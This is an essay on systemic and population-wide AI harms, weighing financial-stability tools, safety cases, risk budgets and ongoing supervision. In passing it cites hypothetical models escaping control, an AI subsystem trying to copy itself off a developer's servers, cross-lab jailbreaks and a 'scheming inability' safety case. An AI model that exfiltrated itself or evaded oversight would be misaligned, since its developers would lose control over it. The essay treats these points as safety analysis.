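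For AI, a supervisor could replace losses with counts of wrong answers about symptoms, and compare the total across all health apps on model M's worst days with the total on its median days. But only about 18 days a year fall in the worst 5 per cent, and the provider may replace the model before the year ends. The measure would also miss the late appointments, because the model's answers are too reassuring by the same small amount every day, which leaves no bad days to compare with good ones. ΔCoVaR is suited to failures that come in bursts, such as outages and faulty updates.

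### What financial authorities say about AI

Cecchetti and colleagues list five sources of systemic financial risk. Banks fund long-term loans with deposits that people can withdraw at once; many firms are exposed to the same shock; firms are exposed to each other; some services have few substitutes; and borrowing magnifies losses. The report crosses these with eleven existing features of AI. In a later policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues single out five of the features:

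| Feature of AI | How it could spread trouble |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of monitoring | Nobody sees indirect exposures, such as those to clients of clients |
| Concentration | Many firms depend on a few providers and cannot cheaply switch if one fails |
| Uniform models | Firms take similar positions and react to bad news in the same way |
| Excessive trust | Users follow the AI without checking, then abandon it together when they discover an error |
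| Speed | Firms react to a shock faster, and the process is harder to stop |

Difficulty of monitoring is the only feature the report connects to all five sources of risk. The report doesn't show how strong its connections are, so it can guide investigation but doesn't rank the dangers. Some of the problem is older than AI. Cecchetti and colleagues note that four suppliers already have more than half the market for financial risk management systems, and that risk managers all learned the same theory from the same textbooks. They think the existing tools are probably sufficient if authorities adjust them, but that concentrated providers and uniform models may call for more fundamental changes.

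By the summer of 2026, the authorities were more worried about cyberattacks. In June, the ESRB, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It published a formal warning in July.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) explains that software makers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the most advanced models can do it in minutes or hours. If many urgent fixes arrive together, a bank has to choose between leaving itself exposed and installing fixes with less testing, which could cause an outage.

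This choice resembles the one in the fire sale. Installing a fix immediately may be sensible for each bank, but if hundreds of banks skip the tests and the fix is faulty, they all go down together. According to the warning, it is also challenging even for a financial institution to keep track of where it uses AI. This matters for any attempt to collect data, because a firm can't report uses it doesn't know about.

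The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, takes a similar view. In August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about advanced AI (summarised in FSB, 2026). *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes his call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey also wants firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", or empty machines (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *Risks arising from frontier AI models*). That would help regardless of which model an attacker used. In October, the FSB completed a set of sound practices for adopting AI, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

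In November, the European Central Bank (ECB) study *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) looked more closely at shared suppliers. It found that AI could expose institutions to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, one bank might use a model to detect fraud and another might use the same model to assess borrowers, so a failure in the model could affect both. Banks can also be exposed through the companies they lend to, if AI changes those companies' businesses.

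Financial firms already depend on outside suppliers for AI. A UK survey found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm. This figure measures dependence on suppliers in general. It doesn't show how many of those systems run on the same model, or how likely they are to fail together. The ECB study could not directly compare the results of surveys of AI use, because they define it differently and ask different people different questions. It calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

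The reports by Cecchetti and colleagues and the ESRB are based on reasoning from known mechanisms, and they don't estimate how likely AI is to cause a financial crisis. They are good evidence that supervisors consider shared AI a plausible source of systemic financial risk, but weak evidence of how large that risk is.

Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the EU's macroprudential authorities cannot regulate AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. The authorities can influence how banks use a model, or oversee its supplier if the law on critical technology suppliers covers it, but they have no say over how the developer trains it.

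### A proposal to supervise AI laboratories like banks

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting the international banking rules known as Basel III to AI developers. The proposal covers only the systems that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Mehta starts there because developers often use their most capable models internally first, few rules apply to that use, and developers directly control it. Released products could be added in a second phase.

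The proposal includes a reporting system in which laboratories, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. A government coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists with a plan ready. The coordinator would also look for links between laboratories, such as shared training data, cloud companies, testing methods and software tools. For example, the same kind of jailbreak would trigger an alert if it worked on models from two laboratories within a set period.

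The other part would set safety requirements for each system according to three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C · A · R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. Suppose two models both have a C of 10 units and an A of 0.8. If one has an R of 0.5 and the other an R of 0.05, their scores are 4 and 0.4. Mehta would set a minimum R for very capable models, because a model that a laboratory keeps isolated may later be connected to many systems.

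Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access counts five times as much as an hour of prompting the model from outside. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with a high ECAR, little testing or inconsistent behaviour would need stronger controls, such as isolation from networks, more audits and slower deployment. Requirements would also tighten for all the leading laboratories when capabilities were advancing quickly, much as banks must hold more capital during a credit boom.

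Mehta presents this as a voluntary pilot and has not tested any of it. The two US agencies that would run it cannot require laboratories to report. The alert for a jailbreak that works on models from several laboratories could also be useful for released products, since many deployments could share the same weakness.

The three measures would be much less help with the late appointments. Reach is relevant, but the consistency score could be misleading, because a model that is slightly too reassuring in every conversation is perfectly consistent. The coordinator combines measures that laboratories calculate for each model, and none of these measures includes what happened to users. Somebody would have to add data on those outcomes to extend the proposal to released products.

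### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank supervisor can add one bank's losses on bad mortgages to another's losses on failed trades because both are in money, but AI harms have no common unit. Suppose one model causes 10,000 late appointments a year and another causes 300 people to be rejected by every employer they apply to. A regulator choosing which provider should face extra requirements would have to decide how many late appointments are as bad as one person shut out of work. It could convert both into money or years of healthy life, but the conversion would depend on the same contested judgement. This is a serious problem for any single score of a model's total risk. It matters less if the regulator looks at one harm at a time, because late appointments at one pharmacy can be added to late appointments at another.

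Banks also file regular accounts under common definitions. Auditors check these accounts, and supervisors can legally inspect the underlying records. Companies that deploy AI have no such routine for reporting its effects. Outsiders can calculate CoVaR for large banks from share prices, as Adrian and Brunnermeier did, because investors constantly revise their view of what a bank is worth. Mehta acknowledges that nothing similar reveals the risk in an AI laboratory, and that supervisors needed decades of reporting before they could measure the connections between banks. AI capabilities can change within weeks or months, so a measure that takes years to develop may describe models no longer in use.

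In a panic, a central bank can stop a fire sale by lending to sound banks so that they don't have to sell their bonds. Mehta notes that no equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread. Ordinary faults are easier to undo in AI than in banking, because a provider can correct a hosted model, while a bank can't take back thousands of bad loans.

Financial supervisors have had trouble seeing the whole system, even though they have money as a common unit and legal access to firms. In his work on AI and financial crises, the economist Jon Danielsson gives two reasons. Different authorities supervise banks, insurers and funds, and they restrict what data they share with each other. Crises are also rare. A typical developed country has one about every 43 years, so a century of good records would contain only two or three, each with different causes.

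The second point applies only to some AI harms. A failure that disables thousands of products at once may be as rare as a banking crisis, in which case a supervisor would have to rely on exercises and imagined scenarios. But every day, people see a doctor later than they should, so researchers could study that harm without waiting for a disaster.

Regulatory silos would be a worse problem for AI, because the effects of a single model can fall within the remits of health, employment, education and financial regulators, none of which can view the whole system as a central bank can. International cooperation would not easily solve this either. In 2026, data-sharing rules were still hampering the Financial Stability Board, even though G20 governments had tasked it with monitoring cross-border risks and its members are the authorities that hold much of the data.

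Finance offers one useful precedent for deciding who should assess population-level risk. The largest bank in a country sees more payments and loans than any other firm, but nobody asks it to certify that the financial system is safe, because it sees only its own customers and has an interest in the answer. Governments instead gave public authorities the power to collect data from many banks and combine it. A model provider is in a similar position to that bank. It would have to supply some of the evidence about late appointments, but a health authority could combine that evidence with the pharmacies' records and data on competing models, if the law let the authority collect them.

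## Whether a safety case can cover population-level harm

A health authority that could combine all this evidence would still have to decide how much is enough. A safety case could settle that question, but engineers developed the method for single plants and vehicles. For a harm spread over thousands of products, it is not obvious what system the safety case would cover.

### Everything one developer deploys

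Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, draw the boundary around a developer's "macrosystem". This means all the AI models it deploys, together with the ordinary software and the people that keep them working and safe. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for restricting the service. The developer then works through six steps:

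1. Describe the macrosystem and the setting in which it will operate.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as terrorists using the model to develop a weapon.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers will follow the terms of service.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one copy of the model and the software that monitors it.
5. Show that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
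6. Show that subsystems are unlikely to cause one by interacting.

The simplest way to do the fifth step is to give each of n subsystems the same independent probability p of causing an unacceptable outcome. The chance that at least one of them does so is then:

Risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million and the developer runs a million subsystems, the risk is about 63 per cent, even though each subsystem looks extremely safe.

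Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because developers can react to failed attempts. If a developer catches one AI subsystem trying to copy itself off the company's servers, it may withdraw all the others before they try. In that case, the risk is the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If the developer catches 99 attempts for every one that succeeds, and the attempts are independent, that chance is about 1 per cent, however many subsystems are running.

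This correction works only for failures that somebody notices. A slightly reassuring answer about a symptom doesn't look like a failed attempt, so the developer has no reason to react. The original formula doesn't help either, because it gives the chance of at least one bad event. With the pharmacy apps, at least one late appointment a year is practically certain, so we need to estimate how many there will be.

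The late appointments would pass the last two steps. Each app adds two delays, which an assessor would accept in step five, and the apps don't affect one another, so the assessor would find no interaction in step six. Step six handles correlated failures better. It covers jailbreaks that spread from one AI system to others, for example, and the researchers suggest giving systems different weaknesses so that one jailbreak won't work on all of them. But they consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

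A developer could fix part of this by adding a total, such as 10,000 late appointments a year, to its list of unacceptable outcomes. The safety case would still omit other developers' models, which can leave no developer responsible for a harm. Under the paper's definition, a macrosystem causes a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. Suppose a party wins an election by 40,000 votes, and two developers' models each added 30,000 votes to its total. If only one of the models had been absent, the party would still have won by 10,000. By this definition, neither developer's macrosystem caused the result, although the party would have lost if both models had been absent.

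### Where later work draws the boundary

Buhl and colleagues write a separate case for each AI system and leave the developer's general approach to a company-wide safety framework. In their sketch, the case expires once extra training or better supporting software has improved the system by more than the case allowed for. Gaining users doesn't trigger a new case, so a model could grow from 1 million users to 300 million under the same one. Their definition of catastrophe includes serious disruption of the social and political order, which might cover a swung election but not late appointments.

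*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the safety case to the whole system in its social setting. An ethical argument at the top rests on arguments about systems, which rest on arguments about the models inside them. The ethical argument has to show that benefits and remaining risks are shared fairly among everyone affected, and that no group bears the risks without sharing the benefits. That requirement would be a good one to apply to job applicants whom every employer rejects. The ethical argument can also draw on several systems, but in the paper's example these are the ground and airborne parts of one navigation service. When twenty employers use separate hiring tools, there is nobody to write an ethical argument that covers all of them.

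Neumann and Singh want audits to follow the supply chain. They describe a worker who tells an employer's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the worker's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about momentary stress. An audit of the whole chain could explain how this happened, but it would examine only one employer's chatbot. The systems that the audit needs to cover may also change, because AI agents can choose new tools and services while they work.

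Feakins and colleagues would have the safety case cover a system from early design until its retirement. They criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to release a model. They also question the focus on catastrophe, asking whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. Both criticisms apply to the late appointments, which build up after release and never amount to a catastrophe. But their approach also needs a duty holder who can accept or reject the remaining risk, and there may be no such duty holder for the total harm across 5,000 companies.

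### One argument in full

Suppose the provider of a chatbot with 300 million users wants to defend the claim that its model changes fewer than 30,000 voting decisions in an election across all channels. It would need to support at least five subclaims.

| Subclaim | Who holds the evidence | How strong it can be |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect is at most 0.01 percentage points per user | Researchers who run trials, with the provider's help | Very weak from a direct trial, moderate if split into steps |
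| The figures cover all use of the model | The provider, cloud companies and deployers | Fairly strong for a closed model, very weak for an open-weight one |
| Effects don't compound | Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly | Good against a large build-up, weak against a small one |
| The contribution of other models is known | Rival providers, and outsiders who test their models | Moderate for what models say, weak for votes |
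| The provider would detect a larger effect in time to act | The provider for answers, pollsters for opinions | Strong for a sudden change in answers, weak for a lean that was always there |

An average effect of 0.01 points on 300 million users comes to 30,000 decisions. That equals the limit, so a small error in any other subclaim would invalidate the argument. A trial to measure the effect directly would need about 390 million people in each arm, more than the model has users. In an eight-week field experiment, Velez and colleagues estimated the change in support for a policy with a standard error of 1.36 points, 136 times the effect the trial would have to detect.

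The provider could make the subclaim easier to test by considering only users who discuss the election with the model. If 2 per cent of users do so, and those conversations change the votes of 0.5 per cent of them, the average effect over all users is 0.01 percentage points. The provider can count the conversations, and a trial with about 157,000 people in each arm could detect an effect of 0.5 points. But this approach assumes that the model doesn't affect anyone else's vote. If it shifted the votes of the other 294 million users by only 0.005 points, through answers on topics such as taxes or crime, that would add 14,700 changed decisions.

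The trial's participants would also have to resemble the real users. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health. The results differed significantly between countries and between topics. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a provider can't replace the trial by counting those techniques in its logs.

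An ordinary trial also measures only the net effect. If the model moved a million voters towards one party and a million towards its rival, the average effect would be zero, although two million people had changed their decision. The provider could use that result to support a claim about the gap between the parties, but not its original claim.

To show that its figures cover all use, the provider would have to include use through resellers and other companies' products, much of which it cannot see. Suppose it can study 210 million of the 300 million users and finds an effect of 0.01 percentage points, or 21,000 decisions. If the effect on the other 90 million is three times as large, it adds 27,000 decisions, for a total of 48,000. A larger effect is plausible because deployers can add their own instructions. In the field experiment, the hidden persuasion came from the researchers' instructions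 to a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so testing either model alone would not have revealed it.

The field experiment provides some evidence against compounding. Velez and colleagues surveyed people in seven of the eight weeks, and the estimated effects stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. But each estimate had a standard error of about 0.02, so the surveys could have missed a small build-up. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later. If the effect always faded at that rate, one such conversation every three weeks would build up to 2.5 times the effect of a single one, raising the provider's 30,000 decisions to 75,000.

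The provider needs to know about other models because people in a trial's control group will probably use one. If that model leans the same way, the trial will show no difference between the groups, however strongly both models influence votes. The top claim would also provide little evidence about the election as a whole, because ten providers could each truthfully claim to change fewer than 30,000 decisions while their models together changed nearly 300,000.

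Finally, an election sets a deadline. In the 2025 misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has about a month to respond to a rising risk, but a provider that releases an update two weeks before polling day has at most two weeks. It can compare the old and new versions' answers to the same political questions within hours. A crude change is easy to notice anyway, as when the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball in May 2025. But comparing versions won't reveal a slight lean that has been there since the model's first release, and because votes are secret, the provider would have to rely on surveys to learn what effect the lean had.

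Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can put a probability on each claim in a safety case and combine the probabilities. If the five subclaims were independent and an assessor were 90 per cent sure of each, which is generous for most of them, the assessor could be only 59 per cent sure that all five held.

The provider could defend the much smaller claim that the model's answers to a published set of political questions lean no further than the previous version's did, and that the model almost never recommends a candidate on the provider's own service. This would be useful evidence in an argument about votes, but someone other than the provider would have to make that argument.

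### Leaving the argument to the provider

The best reason to leave the whole argument to the provider is that the provider can limit exposure without measuring harm, just as a bridge's owner can post a weight limit without predicting every lorry that will cross. A provider can limit how many customers receive an update at once, which subjects the model will advise on, and what an unverified account may do. It can also monitor use and withdraw a model without anybody's permission. The burden of proof would fall on the company that profits from the model, and nobody could shift the blame to another company in the supply chain.

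Limits on how quickly an update reaches customers work well against faulty updates. If an update reaches no more than 10 per cent of customers in its first week, and the provider finds the fault within that week, at most 1,000 of 10,000 applications will fail. The provider doesn't need to know what the applications do, only whether 1,000 failures at once would be tolerable, which depends on how many staff can take over. Staged releases don't protect against a blind spot that every version shares.

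Persuasion is harder to limit. The provider could stop the model from recommending candidates, so fewer users would be exposed to the most direct influence, but the model's answers to questions about immigration and taxes could still lean one way. Capping the number of users would be more effective, but few providers would agree to it.

The provider's argument is strongest for misuse, because the 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues already shows how to make it, including how to keep testing the safeguards after release. But the argument covers only the harm that one company's assistant adds. Ten companies could each stay just below the same threshold and together add almost ten times that much harm, and none of their safety cases would cover attackers who run open-weight models.

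### Linked cases with a public owner

The argument could instead consist of several linked cases. A provider would make a case for its model, deployers would make cases for their products, and a public body would be responsible for the total risk. Each organisation would then vouch only for what it can know. McDermid et al. and Habli et al. already describe how to connect an argument about a general-purpose model to one about the system that uses it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes some of the oversight this would need, with government bodies or accredited third parties checking each case and a registry for sharing approved cases across agencies and sectors.

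Linked cases can leave gaps between them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers could not tell whether that case was meant to cover human misuse or harm from the model's mistakes. If a provider leaves mistakes out of its case and a hospital assumes that the provider included them, neither has dealt with them. The reviewers recommend establishing which part of the overall risk a case covers and, ideally, how it fits with other cases. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to splitting a case by stage of development, because they think it sacrifices the view of the whole. The public body would therefore need its own argument about the total risk, not just a file of approved cases.

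This arrangement suits correlated failure best. A health authority could find out how many hospitals depend on one model and how many patients their staff could handle without it, and no provider or hospital could find out both. The arrangement would also work for the late appointments if the authority asked each of 5,000 pharmacies for a short standard form with its numbers of users and late appointments, rather than a full safety case.

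Public ownership creates a new problem for persuasion, because a government agency that decides how far chatbots may influence voters would answer to politicians who want to win the next election. The body would have to be independent of ministers, and it would be safer if it published its test questions and results but had no power to change a model's answers. For misuse, attackers don't submit safety cases, so the public body could only compare victims' reports with providers' estimates, and some of the harm would always come from people who are trying to hide.

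### Dividing the total into risk budgets

A public body responsible for the total risk might treat it as a risk budget and give each deployment a share that it must not exceed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that a developer can do the same with its own risk tolerance, and allocate more of it to, say, improving a model's coding ability.

Somebody has to choose the total acceptable risk first, and other industries give little guidance. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

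Adding shares is safe in two cases. First, expected harms always add up. If 5,000 apps each cause two extra late appointments on average, together they cause 10,000 on average, whether or not the delays fall on the same days. Second, the chance that at least one deployment fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If 5,000 firms each keep their risk to 1 in 50 million, the chance of any failure is at most 1 in 10,000, however closely the failures are correlated.

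Correlation defeats the budget when the limit concerns how much goes wrong at once. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives it, is:

Acceptable probability per year of 10 × N deaths = 10⁻⁵ / N²

An accident that kills ten people may therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and one that kills 1,000 people at most 1 in a billion. Suppose that a regulator applied this rule separately to 100 hospitals that use the same model, and each showed that its chance of an accident with ten deaths was 1 in 100,000 a year, which meets the limit. If the hospitals always failed together, the chance of 1,000 deaths would also be 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 10,000 times the limit for an accident of that size.

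The regulator could assume the worst and allow each hospital a risk of only 1 in a billion, but no hospital could demonstrate a risk that low. Otherwise it has to estimate the correlation between failures, which requires records from many hospitals. Barrett and colleagues ask that a safety case list its simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. For products that share a model, the assumption that failures are independent would seldom pass that test.

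A simpler problem is that unknown deployments can push the total harm over the budget. If a health authority allows 5,000 apps two late appointments each, and another 1,250 apps unknown to it also cause two each, the total is 12,500 instead of 10,000. The authority could hold back part of the budget for unknown apps if it could estimate how many there are. One method is to compare its register with an independent list. Suppose researchers search app stores and find 1,000 health apps, of which 800 are on the register. The register then probably contains about 80 per cent of all such apps, which would mean there are about 6,250. But this works only if unregistered apps are as easy to find as registered ones. A tool that a company built on an open-weight model for its own staff would probably be on neither list.

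Even a registered app could not show that it had kept to its share. Each app's yearly count of delays varies by chance by about 16 either way, so an allowance of two is impossible to check. The authority could check the total instead, but *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes budgets for the data, hardware and models in an AI system, points out that a total within its limit doesn't prove that each part is within its own limit. One app could cause 5,000 delays while the rest caused few enough to keep the total below 10,000, and that app's users would be much worse off than everyone else.

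A risk budget is still useful where the shares are large enough to measure and the authority knows who holds them. For example, the authority could limit how many of a country's hospitals depend on one model and check this against their contracts.

### Supervision without a safety case

Some people would conclude that population-level harms need permanent supervision instead of a safety case. A safety case supports a claim about a defined system in defined conditions, but people find new uses for a model every week and its provider may replace it within months. Public health authorities track disease, investigate its causes and change the rules, without asking the food industry to prove that a nation's whole diet is safe. On this view, money spent arguing about 30,000 votes would be better spent on surveys, trials and people who can act on the results.

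An approved safety case might do harm by discouraging people from looking for other risks. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics accuse safety cases of creating false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly think they do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a safety case may leave out important risks. It suggests that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, but Feakins and colleagues say that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them.

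The main drawback of giving up safety cases is that a provider could release any model it liked, and the supervisor would have the burden of proving that the model was doing harm. Proving this for small effects could take a trial with millions of people, which the provider would have no reason to help with.

Supervision also suits some harms better than others. Most fraud and cyberattacks are frequent enough for an agency to notice an increase and respond, but responding after an attack that kills thousands of people is too late, so for that kind of misuse a developer should have to make its safety case before release. Supervisors would notice an outage at once and could learn from it, but they would find a shared blind spot only if they tested for it. Regular surveys might reveal that chatbots were shifting political opinion over several years, but any elections affected in the meantime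 could not be rerun.

A safety case can be combined with supervision. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines a case, and Feakins and colleagues expect a case to change throughout a system's life. A safety case could also include a claim about the supervision itself, namely that somebody would detect harm above a stated size by a stated date and have the power to stop it.

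The provider could realistically make such a claim about the late appointments. Each year, it could give a random half of every pharmacy's users a version of the model that always mentions seeing a doctor, and the pharmacies could report how many people in each half delayed seeing one. With 5 million people in each half, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.06 percentage points, or roughly 6,300 late appointments a year if all 10 million users had the ordinary version. The provider would be responsible for running the two versions and correcting the model, the pharmacies would be responsible for the counts, and the health authority would decide whether 6,300 undetected delays are acceptable.
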